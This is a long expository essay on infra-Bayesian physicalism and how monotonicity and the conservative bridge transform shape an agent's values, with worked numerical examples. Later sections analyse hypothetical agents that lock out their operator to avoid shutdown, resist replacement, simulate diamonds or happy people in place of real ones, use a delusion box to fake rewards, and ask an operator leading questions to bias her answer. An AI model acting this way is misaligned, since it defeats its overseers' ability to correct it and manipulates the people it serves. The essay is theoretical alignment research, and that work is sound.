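The first response Kosoy and Appel list is that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors didn't need to think of themselves as one program among many, and people took centuries to stop treating the human mind as metaphysically special. Human preferences might therefore require a theory of Cartesian agents who live in a physicalist universe. Such agents might need to add something to their physics, such as a theory that predicts which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. Kosoy later added a stranger version, in which people who thought for long enough would come to believe in a physicalist deity or simulator, and would be right to do so by their own standards.

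If this response is correct, it explains human preferences but also means they are harder to give to an AI, because a physicalist AI can't adopt a loss that its own reasoning turns into something else. Kosoy later mentioned "transcartesian" agents as another way to explain or avoid the principle. A transcartesian agent regards itself as an ordinary part of the universe but treats one other agent, such as its user, as special. Its loss can depend on that user's history of actions and observations. Such a history isn't a set of running programs, so the loss can rank some histories as worse than an empty one. But every hypothesis again needs a bridge rule, this time from physics to the user's experience, with the problems that bridge rules bring.

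The remaining possibility is that the mathematics is wrong. Kosoy and Appel mention a simple repair, which keeps only the members of Br(Θ) in which as little as possible is running, together with their mixtures. In the example with outcomes a and b, the agent would no longer have to consider the possibility that the program certainly runs. They didn't adopt this repair because it breaks the agreement between coarse and detailed descriptions of the same world, which they expected to harm the agent's ability to learn. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the monotonicity requirement the biggest limitation of the earlier theory and removes it by changing the definitions.

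## Whether monotonicity favours simpler ontologies

Kosoy and Appel's agent considers hypotheses that describe the world in different ontologies, some in terms of tables and screens, others in terms of atoms or quantum fields. A coarse description leaves out many physical details that might depend on a program. Monotonicity concerns how many programs run, so it could in principle bias the agent towards coarse descriptions or away from them. Such a bias could take three forms:

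- Hypotheses with simpler ontologies get more weight in the agent's prior.
- The agent expects a lower loss under a simpler ontology.
- The agent acts on simpler values than the ones its designer wrote down.

Neither Kosoy and Appel nor Ogren asks the question in this form, so the answers here are inferences from their definitions and theorems. Monotonicity does not affect the prior. If anything, it raises the expected loss under a coarse description. It does tend to simplify the agent's values by removing dislikes, but the remaining values can concern programs of any complexity.

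### The simplicity prior

The prior gives each hypothesis i a weight ζᵢ, and the weights sum to 1. Because the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately and then averages the results, the loss of a policy π is also an average:

loss of π = Σ ζᵢ · lossᵢ(π), summed over all hypotheses i,

where lossᵢ(π) is the worst expected loss of π under hypothesis i.

Neither the loss function nor the bridge transform changes the weights on hypotheses, so monotonicity can't give a simple ontology more weight. Kosoy and Appel suggest a simplicity prior like AIXI's, which gives less weight to hypotheses with longer descriptions, but they leave its exact definition for later work.

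Even a simplicity prior doesn't favor an ontology just because it is coarse, since a coarse description can be long. The equations of quantum field theory are short and apply to every table in the universe, whereas an ontology of tables needs a rule for what counts as a table. Someone can always specify a coarse ontology by taking a finer one and adding a rule about which details to ignore, but the rule takes extra bits.

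What counts as simple depends on where the theory puts the agent. Kosoy and Appel argue that AIXI can't easily learn everything a selfish physicalist agent could, even though it considers every computable environment. Translating the physicalist agent's prior into a Cartesian one requires the agent's source code, which by their measure can't be short if the agent is highly intelligent. An intelligent Cartesian agent therefore gives physicalism a small prior weight and needs a lot of data to learn it. The opposite translation also requires the source code, so an intelligent physicalist agent gives little weight to a world with a sharp boundary around itself. This is a preference for impersonal descriptions, but it has nothing to do with monotonicity.

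The prior might not need physical ontologies. When a reader asked what physical states add to the theory, Kosoy answered that it might be possible to do without them, since the loss depends only on γ and α. She later sketched a prior without them. Each hypothesis is a Turing machine that takes two computational universes, γ and γ′, and decides whether γ′ is compatible with the physical world when γ is the true one. The machine can look up the output of any program in either universe, and it has a supply of random bits and another of bits with no known probabilities. It may rule out γ′ only if at least one program it looked up has different outputs in the two universes.

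For example, a machine might look up 7 × 9 in both universes and rule γ′ out if the answers differ. This machine describes a world that runs this multiplication and no unrelated program. A simplicity prior would give shorter machines more weight. A machine could still contain a theory of fields or atoms, but only because the theory was a short way to specify which programs run.

### What a finer description reveals

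Kosoy and Appel prove two theorems about what happens when a hypothesis becomes more informative. Proposition 2.9 covers an agent that becomes less uncertain but keeps describing the world in the same terms. If Θ₁ is contained in Θ₂, then Br(Θ₁) is contained in Br(Θ₂). *Infra-Bayesian physicalism proofs part I* gives the proof. A contribution belongs to Br(Θ₁) if every way of swapping computational universes and deleting the excluded weight gives a member of Θ₁. Every member of Θ₁ is also in Θ₂, so the contribution also belongs to Br(Θ₂).

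Proposition 2.10 covers a change of ontology. Let t be a map that takes each fine state to the coarse state it belongs to. For instance, t could take every arrangement of atoms in a room to a list of the furniture. The agent could apply the bridge transform to a fine hypothesis Θ and then blur the result with t, or it could blur Θ first and then apply the transform. The proposition says that

t(Br(Θ)) is contained in Br(t(Θ)).

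The test for membership changes γ and deletes weight but never alters the physical state. Blurring the states before the swap therefore gives the same result as blurring them after it, so a contribution that passes the test for the fine hypothesis also passes it for the coarse one.

The worst expected loss is a maximum over a set, and the maximum over a smaller set can't be larger. So when an agent learns more, or describes the same world in more detail, its worst expected loss from any given policy stays the same or falls. Kosoy and Appel explain that greater detail means more programs are running, which lowers the loss. The inequality also holds for a designer's loss that penalizes a program for running, but in that case the reason is that the agent already had to allow for the program running when it used the coarse description.

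Extra detail lowers the loss only if it depends on programs in a way the coarse description doesn't capture. Suppose a coarse description includes what a screen shows, and a finer one adds the pattern of dust on the glass. If the dust depends on programs only through what the screen shows, both descriptions lead to the same beliefs about which programs run, by Proposition 2.11.

The original theory therefore gives the agent no reason to expect a lower loss under a coarser ontology. It doesn't lead the agent to favour finer ontologies either, because a hypothesis doesn't gain prior weight by implying a low loss.

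### The new definition of a hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel accepted monotonicity because of these theorems. A coarse view can agree with every finer one only if it already allows for any program that a finer view might reveal.

Kosoy later described a way to drop this requirement in a note in her shortform, and Ogren worked it out in full. The repair begins with what counts as a hypothesis. The new hypotheses, which Ogren calls computationalist hypotheses, are beliefs about γ and α alone. Under the old theory, such a belief Θ was legitimate only if the original bridge transform returned it unchanged when α served as the physical state. This forced Θ to include every possibility in which more programs run. Ogren requires only two things:

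1. Θ gives weight only to pairs (γ, α) in which γ is an element of α.
2. For every function s: Γ → Γ, replacing γ with s(γ) in every pair, and deleting the weight wherever s(γ) is not in α, turns each member of Θ into another member of Θ.

The second condition stops the agent from being certain of a program's output unless the program runs. Suppose the product of 7 and 9 can only be 63 or 42. If Θ allows for a world in which the product is 63 but nothing physical depends on it, then Θ must also allow for one in which the product is 42 and nothing physical depends on it. If something does compute the product, α is {63}, and Θ can allow for only 63. Neither condition adds possibilities in which more programs run, so a hypothesis can now specify that a program isn't running.

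The second condition still rules out some hypotheses, as Proposition 4 in Ogren's article shows. Suppose a laboratory computer runs a long simulation Q exactly when a short program P outputs 0, and P can only output 0 or 1. Then P must be running. If it weren't, α would contain both a universe in which P outputs 0 and one in which it outputs 1. By the second condition, the hypothesis would have to allow either universe to be the true one with the same α. But α settles whether Q runs, so Q's running couldn't depend on P's output. If P has more than two possible outputs, the world may run it only in part. For instance, if Q runs whenever P outputs an even digit, α has to settle only whether the digit is even.

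The intersection or a weighted mixture of several computationalist hypotheses is also a computationalist hypothesis, as is the smallest convex set that contains two of them. Ogren treats this as weak evidence that the definition is natural. Kosoy notes that under the old definition, some of these operations could produce a hypothesis that wasn't computationalist.

### The conservative bridge transform

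The agent still needs a way to get from a theory of physics to a belief about which programs run. The conservative bridge transform does this in four steps:

1. Apply the original bridge transform to the joint belief about programs and physics.
2. Keep only the maximal members of the result. These are the contributions in which no weight can move to a larger α, and to which no weight can be added, without leaving the set.
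3. For each of these and each function s, swap γ for s(γ), delete the weight wherever s(γ) is outside α, and add what remains to the collection.
4. Add all weighted averages and limit points, and then every contribution that is nowhere larger than one already in the collection.

The second step removes monotonicity. A larger α means that fewer programs run, so the step discards any possibility in which a program runs unnecessarily. Kosoy interprets this as meaning that a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. The third step makes the result satisfy Ogren's second condition. The last step adds contributions with smaller weights, but it doesn't make α smaller, so it doesn't restore monotonicity.

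In the earlier example of a program that influences two physical outcomes, a and b, the original transform allows the program to run with any probability from 0.5 to 1. The conservative transform allows only 0.5, so an agent that dislikes the program no longer has to plan for the case where it certainly runs.

Ogren also proves that the conservative transform is idempotent (Proposition 3). If the agent uses α itself as the physical state and applies the transform to a computationalist hypothesis, it gets the same hypothesis back. The manifest facts are therefore a complete ontology for the agent's purposes, since they contain everything the transform could extract from physics. It also follows that every computationalist hypothesis, including those in which certain programs don't run, is the conservative transform of some joint belief.

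### One program under two descriptions

An example, which is not in either article, shows how the two transforms treat coarse descriptions. A screen shows a program's output, which is 0 or 1, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which. The fine description has one physical state for each digit the screen could show, while the coarse description has a single state, "there is a screen".

Under the fine description, a different output would mean a different physical state, so both transforms imply that the program runs. Under the coarse description, the state is the same whatever the program outputs. The original transform then leaves open whether the program runs, while the conservative transform implies that it doesn't.

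Suppose the designer likes the program and sets the loss to 0 if it runs and 1 if it doesn't. Another designer dislikes it and does the reverse. The worst expected losses are:

| Transform | Description | Loss if the designer likes the program | Loss if the designer dislikes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Coarse | 1 | 1 |
| Original | Fine | 0 | 1 |
| Conservative | Coarse | 1 | 0 |
| Conservative | Fine | 0 | 1 |

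Adding detail never raises the loss under the original transform, as Proposition 2.10 requires, but under the conservative transform it raises the loss for a disliked program from 0 to 1, so the proposition fails. A coarse description can therefore have a lower loss than a fine one only under the conservative transform, which counts whatever a description leaves out as not running.

Ogren gives a counterexample to Proposition 2.9 for the conservative transform. It also has one program, whose output is 1 or 2, and one physical state. At first the agent has no information about the output or about any connection between programs and physics, and under the conservative transform it concludes that the program isn't running. When it learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program is running, because a fact that the agent takes for granted is always manifest. Learning this led it to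 a possibility that it had previously excluded. Under the original transform, its beliefs would only have narrowed. Ogren remarks that in the state of complete ignorance, the conservative transform "confidently states that there is absolutely no connection between computations and physics."

This presumption can affect what the agent does. In the earlier example, a machine would produce a diamond, but its controller runs a simulation of a person in pain. The loss is 10 if the universe runs the simulation, plus 1 if there is no diamond. Suppose a coarse hypothesis describes the machine and the diamond but not the inside of the controller, while a fine hypothesis describes all three. With the conservative transform, using the machine has a loss of 0 under the coarse hypothesis and 10 under the fine one. Leaving it off has a loss of 1 under both. If the fine hypothesis has weight w, the expected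 loss from using the machine is 10w, so the agent uses it whenever w is below 10%.

The repair is still an improvement, since an agent with the original transform uses the machine whatever the weights are. But an agent with the repaired theory avoids the harm only if its prior gives enough weight to detailed descriptions. A simplicity prior might help, because the laws of physics apply inside the controller as they do everywhere else. A hypothesis that includes the controller may therefore need no extra bits, while one that leaves it out may need a rule for where to stop.

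### Which hypotheses influence the policy

Whatever its prior weight, a hypothesis influences the agent's choice only if some policies have lower losses than others under it. Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 90% and describes a universe that never runs the agent, and every policy has a loss of 0.5 under it. A second hypothesis has a weight of 10% and describes a universe that does run the agent, and two policies have losses of 0.2 and 0.6 under it. The overall losses of these two policies are 0.47 and 0.51, and the whole difference comes from the second hypothesis.

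Kosoy and Appel consider it an advantage of their theory that a physicalist agent gives more influence to hypotheses that make its existence likely. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it can't favor a theory such as evolution for explaining why the agent exists. But hypotheses with too many copies of the agent usually lose influence. If a universe runs the agent with every possible history of observations, almost everything happens whatever the agent does, so its policy makes little difference to the loss. Kosoy and Appel mention an exception for losses that depend only on the agent's actions, not its observations, but they find such losses contrived.

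The same reasoning applies to descriptions that are too coarse to show what the agent's actions do. Suppose the agent can press a button that runs a program it likes and displays the output on a screen. A coarse hypothesis with 99.9% of the weight leaves out the screen, so the loss under it is 1 whether or not the agent presses the button. A fine hypothesis has the remaining 0.1%, and under it pressing the button lowers the loss from 1 to 0. The agent presses the button because doing so lowers its total loss from 1 to 0.999.

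If pressing the button also adds a loss of 0.01, the agent doesn't press it, because the coarse hypothesis now counts against pressing and the total loss would rise to 1.009. A heavy weight on coarse hypotheses can therefore make the agent unwilling to accept a loss in exchange for benefits that those hypotheses don't describe. This comes from the prior and would happen with either transform.

### Simpler values, but not simpler ontologies

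Under the original transform, the agent acts on the monotone version of its designer's loss, which is often simpler. In the example of the red and green rooms, the designer's loss has four values and depends on both programs, whereas the monotone version has two values and depends only on whether the universe runs R. The monotone version also never takes much longer to describe than the designer's loss f, because its description only needs to add "take the highest value of f over all subsets of α that contain γ" to the description of f, and this takes a fixed number of bits.

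This kind of simplicity has little to do with ontology. The designer's loss is already a function of programs, and monotonicity keeps the designer's likes and discards the dislikes, however complicated the programs are. If a designer wants the universe to run a detailed simulation of a rainforest and not to run a game of noughts and crosses, the agent keeps only the first preference, even though it is the more complicated one.

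Making a loss monotone can turn a dislike of one computation into a desire for another. Suppose Q simulates an injured person in pain, R simulates the same person recovering, and the designer sets the loss to 1 if the universe runs Q without R and to 0 otherwise. The monotone version is 0 whenever R runs and 1 whenever it doesn't, because Q might then be running somewhere without R. The agent therefore wants R to run whether or not Q does, although the designer cared about R only as a remedy for Q.

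The monotonicity principle also allows a dislike of what a program outputs, as long as the dislike doesn't depend on whether the program runs. The principle compares different sets α for the same γ, so a loss that depends only on γ is always monotone. A designer could therefore penalize an agent whose own code outputs "betray" after a certain history, even if that history never occurs. The conservative transform makes this workaround unnecessary, since ordinary dislikes then count too.

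### Learning that a program is not running

The repair lets an agent believe that a program isn't running, but the agent may not have been able to learn this. Kosoy thinks monotonicity still reflects something true about learning. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that one isn't, and she expects this to limit the guarantees anyone can prove.

Suppose that each day an agent can shut down a hidden computer for the day, which adds 1 to its loss. In one world the computer runs a simulation that adds 10 to the agent's loss each day it is left on, and in the other it runs nothing. The agent observes the same things in both worlds, whatever it does. If it always shuts the computer down, its loss in the harmless world is 1 a day higher than that of an agent that knew which world it was in. If it never does, its loss in the harmful world is 9 a day higher.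 Even if it shuts the computer down on only some days, its excess loss over T days is at least 0.9T in one of the two worlds, so its average daily excess can't go to zero in both.

Under the original transform, the agent doesn't face this problem. Its worst case always includes the simulation, so never paying is the best policy in both worlds. Knowing which hypothesis is true would not help the agent, which gets its guarantee by giving up on preventing the harm.

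Researchers have recently proved stronger guarantees for infra-Bayesian learners, but only in the Cartesian setting. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study a learner that chooses an action in each of T rounds, sees an observation and calculates its reward from the action and observation. Each hypothesis assigns every action a convex set of distributions over observations. An adversary picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's set and can base its choice on everything that has happened so far. The learner's regret is how far its expected total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the true hypothesis from the start. Appel and Kosoy characterize the sets of hypotheses for which regret can grow as T raised to a power below 1. In one special case it grows roughly as √T, so with a hundred times as many rounds, the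 average shortfall per round is about a tenth as large. They don't address how much computation the learner needs.

Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, present a learner that achieves roughly the same rate in polynomial time on problems where hidden linear equations restrict the average outcome of each action. They also show that several small generalizations of the problem are NP-hard, which makes a fast algorithm for them very unlikely.

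A simpler version of the learner starts by assuming that average outcomes lie in a very small region. It plays in long blocks, repeating one action throughout each. With a million rounds, a block would be 10,000 rounds long. If a block's average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

This learner may never discover the true equations. If the adversary keeps to a narrower range of outcomes than the equations allow, no amount of data reveals the rest. Kosoy and Pathak point out that this does no harm, because the learner doesn't need to know about possibilities that the adversary never uses. The learner's reward depends only on its action and the outcome it sees, so if the adversary starts to use a new possibility, the learner can notice and adjust. A physicalist agent that wrongly presumes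 a program isn't running has no such protection, because the program can increase the agent's loss every day without changing anything the agent sees.

Ogren calls the lack of a connection to learning theory the biggest remaining gap in infra-Bayesian physicalism. Researchers would first have to define regret for a physicalist agent in a way that makes learning possible, and then prove bounds on it. Kosoy has proposed a definition. She argues that an agent generally can't learn about the physical universe by trial and error, because some mistakes are irreversible, but that it can learn what programs output if it has enough computing power.

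Her proposed agent therefore has a training phase in which it runs simulations and receives no observations from outside. It uses the results to write a program that controls its actions in the world. Her definition requires that the agent's average shortfall shrink towards zero as the available computing time grows. The definition excludes the side effects of the simulations, including any loss directly from running them, because the agent couldn't experiment freely if each simulation might add to its loss.

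In this design, training changes only what the agent believes about the outputs of programs. Its beliefs about which programs the universe runs, given those outputs, come from a fixed prior. If a program has no effect on anything the agent can observe, the agent's belief about whether the universe runs it still depends on that prior, however long the agent trains.

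## What such an agent would be motivated to do

Nobody has built a physicalist agent, but we can infer a good deal about how one would behave from its loss function and bridge transform. A designer can make the agent dislike a program only if it uses the conservative transform, so the choice of transform matters for shutdown, copying and harmful simulations. That choice doesn't affect whether the agent prefers a real diamond to a simulated one.

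### Shutdown

Suppose a selfish robot can run for ten days, and its loss is the share of those days that it spends in the rain. Its operator wants to switch it off after six dry days. Kosoy and Appel's selfish loss counts every missing day as the worst possible day, so shutdown gives the robot a loss of 0.4. If it locks the operator out, and each of the other four days has a 90% chance of rain, its expected loss is 0.36, so it resists. It would be indifferent only if rain were certain on all four days. Harm to the operator is irrelevant to it, because its loss depends only on its own experiences.

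Counting a missing day as half a rainy day to fix this has no effect under the original transform. The robot can't rule out that something, somewhere, runs it through four more days, all wet, so its worst case after shutdown is still 0.4.

Under the conservative transform, the robot can believe that shutdown is the end. It then accepts shutdown, expecting a loss of 0.2. But if it expects a 90% chance of rain every day from the start, it will also try to switch itself off on the first morning, because ten missing days give a loss of 0.5 and ten days of running give 0.9. Counting a missing day as 0.9 of a rainy day would make it indifferent, but only while the chance of rain stays at exactly 90%. The repair lets a designer choose the robot's attitude to being switched off, but doesn't make the robot leave the decision to its operator.

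A more familiar reason for a diamond maximizer to avoid shutdown is that it can't make diamonds while it is off. This reason is the same under both transforms, and it disappears if a better diamond maker is ready to take over. For agents that aren't selfish, Kosoy and Appel's worst outcome is the destruction of everything that matters to the agent, which need not include its own death. Their recipe for hidden states is an exception because it gives no credit for anything that happens after the agent stops running. A diamond maximizer with that loss would resist being replaced even by a better one.

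### Copies

Exact duplicates don't count, so if two servers run a robot through the same history, the robot loses nothing if one shuts down and gains nothing if a third is added, whichever transform it uses. It may still want a spare server so that its life continues if the first one breaks.

Copies with different histories do affect the loss. Suppose the robot must bet on a wheel with ten numbers, and its loss is 0 if it wins and 1 if it doesn't. Alone, it expects a loss of 0.9. It could instead run ten copies of itself and show each one a different number to bet on. One of them is sure to win, so under the best-copy rule the robot's loss is 0, even though the other nine copies lose.

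Without monotonicity, whether the robot copies itself depends on how the designer defines the loss. If the loss is the average over copies, it is 0.9 with one copy or ten, so the robot has no reason to copy itself. If the loss is that of the worst-off copy, copying raises it from 0.9 to 1, so the robot avoids copying itself.

Monotonicity does have the advantage of protecting an agent from one kind of threat. Someone might threaten to run a thousand copies of the robot in misery unless it hands over its passwords. A monotone agent has no reason to comply, because extra copies never make things worse for it. An agent that cares about its average or worst-off copy has to take the threat seriously. The monotone agent can still be threatened with being switched off or bribed with a pleasant simulation.

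### A simulated life

An agent can offer itself the same bribe. The following case is an inference from Kosoy and Appel's definition of the selfish loss. Suppose the agent's life would have a loss of 0.6 without special effort and 0.4 with hard work. The agent also has a computer on which it can run its own code through a complete simulated life with a loss of 0.1.

The best-copy rule gives the agent a loss of 0.1 if it runs the simulation, whether or not it works hard. From then on, its original life matters to it only if that life could end with a loss below 0.1. If the simulation has a 10% chance of failing completely, working hard still lowers the expected loss, but only from 0.15 to 0.13. Without the simulation, working hard would lower it by 0.2. The agent also no longer has a reason to resist shutdown once the simulation is complete. An operator could therefore get its cooperation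 by simulating a pleasant life for it first.

The simulated life has to meet the usual conditions for an experienced history. The computer must run the agent's code at every step, so it can't simulate only the last day and add false memories of a happy life. The actions must be ones the code would output. Any results the simulated agent gets from its own computer must also be correct, so a simulator can't satisfy a mathematician by giving them false theorems.

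The life must also run to its end, because the rule fills in missing steps with the worst case, a loss of 1. Suppose a life has 100 steps, the loss is the average over the steps, and each simulated step has a loss of 0.1. A simulation that stops after 90 steps has a loss of 0.19 instead of 0.1. A simulation needs at least 45 steps to have a lower loss than an original life with a loss of 0.6, and at least 67 if the original life has a loss of 0.4.

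Under these conditions, self-simulation takes a lot of computing power, because the computer has to simulate all the thinking the agent would do in a lifetime. But an agent with the best-copy rule and enough computing power would still spend its effort building a good simulator and neglect the life it already has, whether or not that counts as wireheading.

Other rules give different results:

| Rule | No simulation, no effort | No simulation, effort | Simulation, no effort | Simulation, effort |
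|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-off copy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average over copies | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Worst-off copy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The average rule weakens the incentive to simulate but doesn't remove it. Nine simulated lives that differ in some detail, each with a loss of 0.1, lower the average to 0.15 without any effort. The worst-off rule removes the incentive, and hard work keeps its full value. But a single copy with a loss of 0.9 anywhere in the universe would make the agent's own efforts worthless to it.

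The average and worst-off rules both need the conservative transform. Under the original transform, the agent would have to allow for a copy of itself living the worst possible life. The worst-off rule would then give a loss of 1 in all four columns, so the agent would have no reason to do anything.

### Simulated diamonds

Kosoy told Filan that a physicalist paperclip maximizer wants the universe to run a simulation of physics that contains a lot of paperclips. Because it values simulated and real paperclips equally, it will produce whichever takes fewer resources. A diamond maximizer will do the same with diamonds, under either transform.

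Whether making diamonds or simulating them takes fewer resources depends on how the programmer defined "diamond". A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms. If the definition refers to the motion of every atom, an ordinary simulation of the diamond would need an enormous computer, and the most efficient device for running the program may be a real diamond. If the definition refers only to large-scale properties such as shape and hardness, a laptop could simulate a warehouse full of diamonds.

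Even the atomic definition may not be safe, because a written proof of what a program outputs can count as running it, as in the case of Alice and her notebook. In classical physics, a perfect crystal at rest does not change. A short proof of this would establish the output of the diamond program for a crystal of any size the programmer allowed for. Under the definitions as written, an agent could then get most of the available credit by writing out the proof and keeping it.

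A designer could respond by giving credit only to histories that begin with the Earth as it was when she switched the agent on. A lone crystal would then earn nothing, and the agent would need to simulate the whole planet. This loss is monotone, so it would work under either transform. But the designer can describe only a tiny part of the Earth's state, and a simulation would have to match only that part.

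The same problem arises for agents that care about people. Filan suggested that a kind physicalist agent might want many programs that simulate people taking nice baths and eating tasty food, and Kosoy accepted this as one way to write such a loss. The agent could then lower its loss either by helping living people or by simulating happy ones. Someone who shares Kosoy's view of simulations may be content with the second option, but the living people who needed help probably wouldn't be.

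### Thinking as an act

A physicalist agent's own computer is part of the universe, so the programs it runs while thinking count like any others. If it simulates a person in pain to predict what the person will do, the universe runs a person in pain. Ogren calls this mindcrime and lists it among the problems the theory handles by default, because a physicalist agent treats a person's program the same whether it runs in a human brain, on a supercomputer or in the agent's own mind.

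This is true only of an agent whose loss can depend on which programs run. Suppose an AI is planning an operation and wants to predict how the patient would react if the anesthetic failed. It can run a full simulation of the patient, which is right 99% of the time, or use a rule of thumb, which is right 90% of the time. A wrong prediction has a loss of 5, and running a simulation of the patient in agony has a loss of 10.

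| Transform | Expected loss, full simulation | Expected loss, rule of thumb | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10.05 | 0.5 | Rule of thumb |
| Original | 10.05 | 10.5 | Full simulation |

Under the original transform, the AI has to allow that the simulated patient may be running somewhere else, so the penalty applies to the rule of thumb too, and the AI picks the more accurate method. Under the conservative transform, it can believe that nothing runs the simulation unless it does so itself, and it has a strong reason not to run it. As with the controller of the diamond machine, this works only if the AI's hypotheses describe its own computer in enough detail.

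The rule of thumb is acceptable because an agent can know something about a program's output without the universe running the program in full. In Ogren's example, a straight man who dislikes getting wet can tell that he wouldn't enjoy being kissed by another man in a thunderstorm. He doesn't need to work out exactly how his brain would respond. Similarly, suppose the simulation of the patient outputs one of 1,024 detailed records of the patient's reaction, and the AI's general knowledge rules out all but 200 of them. The manifest facts still allow those 200 outputs, so the universe has run the simulation only in part.

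The designer therefore has to decide how heavily to penalize a partial run. If the penalty applies only when a single record is left, the AI can work out nine of the ten bits needed to identify the record, leaving two possibilities, and stop without penalty. A penalty that grows as the possibilities shrink would be safer. The program also needs a detailed output. If it outputs only "pain" or "no pain", it counts as running whenever someone knows for certain that surgery without anesthetic hurts, because that knowledge already settles the answer.

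Ogren warns that an agent's fear of mindcrime may interfere with its learning. The agent often can't find out what a program does without running it. Suppose one unfamiliar program in a thousand simulates terrible suffering, with a loss of 10,000, and the agent learns something worth 1 from each program it runs. The expected loss from each run is 10, so the agent runs none of them and never finds out which ones are harmless.

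Ogren suggests that the agent may need to be a little more willing to take this risk, for example by ignoring mindcrime on a single trusted computer. This would let the agent experiment again. But the agent would run most of its simulations on that computer, so the exemption could cover most of the harm. The exemption is also awkward to write into a loss function, because the loss doesn't depend on where a program runs.

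### Giving an AI its user's loss

Kosoy and Appel tried to estimate how much harm monotonicity would do if an AI worked for a human user. In their toy model, the user, like the agent that wants gliders, cares about the history of a cellular automaton. The AI has somehow learned the user's loss and acts on a monotone version of it, which counts only the best history that the universe runs. They argue that in all probable scenarios the result would be close to the best one for the user. They expect the problems to be even milder in designs where the AI imitates people and doesn't have to learn a loss function.

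Kosoy and Appel identify two kinds of situation in which the AI could choose badly. In the first, it has to choose between the destruction of everything and a future that is even worse. A monotone AI always picks the worse future. They reply that if these are the only options left, something must already have gone terribly wrong.

In the second case, the AI creates several worlds that have no contact with one another, some good and some bad for the user, and counts only the good ones. Kosoy and Appel think it would usually have no incentive to do this, but they mention an exception in a footnote. An AI with several users might compromise by giving each of them a separate world, and one user's world might contain atrocities against a copy of another.

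Here is an invented example of how this could go wrong. Suppose a shared world would give Alice and Bob a loss of 0.3 each. If they had separate worlds, Alice's would give her a loss of 0.1 and Bob a loss of 1, while Bob's would give him a loss of 0.1 and Alice a loss of 0.8. The AI counts only the best world for each user, so it compares a total loss of 0.2 for separate worlds with 0.6 for the shared one, and separates them. But if each user cares equally about both worlds, Alice's average loss is 0.45 and Bob's is 0.55, for a total of 1.0, and both would have preferred to share.

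The estimate looks too optimistic for two reasons. First, an AI has an everyday incentive to create small bad worlds, because simulating people helps it predict them. Under the original transform, the surgical AI runs the agonizing simulation even though it has only one patient to please and isn't choosing between destruction and something worse. Second, an AI that counts only the best history can lose its incentive to improve the world its user lives in, because once it has simulated a better society, improving the existing one no longer lowers its loss. Kosoy and Appel call for a more careful analysis and say they could easily have overlooked some failures.

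Matolcsi, who opposes relying on arguments of this kind, doesn't want anyone to build a powerful, independent AI that maximizes a utility function and depends on a string of philosophical assumptions. He thinks an agent that can't treat any event as bad makes an already difficult problem much harder. Kosoy replied that she is suggesting research that might one day justify enough confidence in the assumptions, not calling for anyone to build such an AI now. She agrees that nobody is close to that confidence. But the estimate depends on the AI rarely or never facing certain choices, and facing one of them just once might be enough for a very powerful AI to do enormous harm.

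Kosoy also proposes a way for an AI to learn its user's loss. She first called it PreDCA, for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, and describes a later version, Physicalist Superimitation, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). For each hypothesis about the world, the AI would use the bridge transform to find which programs are running, then use a mathematical measure of agency to identify which of them are agents and infer what they want. It would recognize its user as the agent with which it has the closest two-way contact early on, since the user can see everything the AI outputs and the AI can see much of what the user does. It would then pursue the user's goals more effectively than the user can. The AI infers these goals from the user as they were before it had any influence, so it gains nothing by changing the user's mind. The proposal is still informal, and it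 requires working out what people want from how they behave, which is difficult. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* warns that human biases may be too numerous and systematic for even a very capable method to separate from people's real preferences, and that acting on the biases could have awful consequences.

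## Comparison with wireheading and reward tampering

A physicalist agent that simulates diamonds instead of making them looks a lot like a wireheading agent. By the time Kosoy and Appel published their theory, researchers had spent a decade studying wireheading in agents that value rewards, observations or modelled physical states. Each kind of agent can take different shortcuts.

### The delusion box

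In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents similar to AIXI would use a "delusion box", a device that can alter everything the agent observes. At each step, the agent picks an ordinary action and a program d for the box to run, then sees d(o) instead of the true observation o. The box changes nothing until the agent reprograms it.

A reinforcement learner receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so if it has a box that controls its observations, it can set the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let p be the probability it gives to having such a box, and r the average reward it expects if it has one and doesn't use it. Trying to use the box gives an expected average reward of at least p. Not using it gives at most p·r + (1 − p), because the agent can't get more than 1 in a world without a box. The agent will therefore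 use the box once p exceeds 1/(2 − r), if it hasn't already. If r is 0.5, that threshold is two thirds, and the agent may explore until p exceeds it.

A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations meet some goal, halved for every step it takes. Suppose honest work takes ten steps, while faking the right observations takes three steps with a box that lets the agent alter what it observes. The agent uses the box if the probability p that this works exceeds 2³/2¹⁰, or 1/128. A prediction-seeking agent, which wants to predict its next observation correctly, uses the box to show itself something predictable.

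The knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, is the only one that doesn't consistently use the box. It can't learn anything about the world behind the box from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows how its environment works, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. But this agent only seeks knowledge, so it is of little use to a designer who wants diamonds.

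### Utility without a reward signal

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that apply a utility function to their interaction history instead of collecting rewards. If the designer isn't sure which utility function is right, the agent has a pool of candidates and learns how much weight to give each. The value of a policy is then

Σ P(h) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h),

where the first sum is over the histories h that the policy might lead to and the second is over the candidate functions U.

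This agent may have a reason to interfere with the evidence about its values, even though it doesn't care about a reward signal for its own sake. Armstrong (2015) calls this problem *Motivated Value Selection*. Suppose an AI thinks its operator is equally likely to want diamond or graphite. Graphite is easier to make, so the AI can achieve a utility of 0.9 if she wants graphite and 0.5 if she wants diamond. Asking her a neutral question about which she wants has an expected utility of 0.7. The AI could instead ask a leading question that always gets the answer "graphite". If P(U | h) is calculated as if her answers were always accurate, the leading question has an expected utility of 0.9, so the AI asks it.

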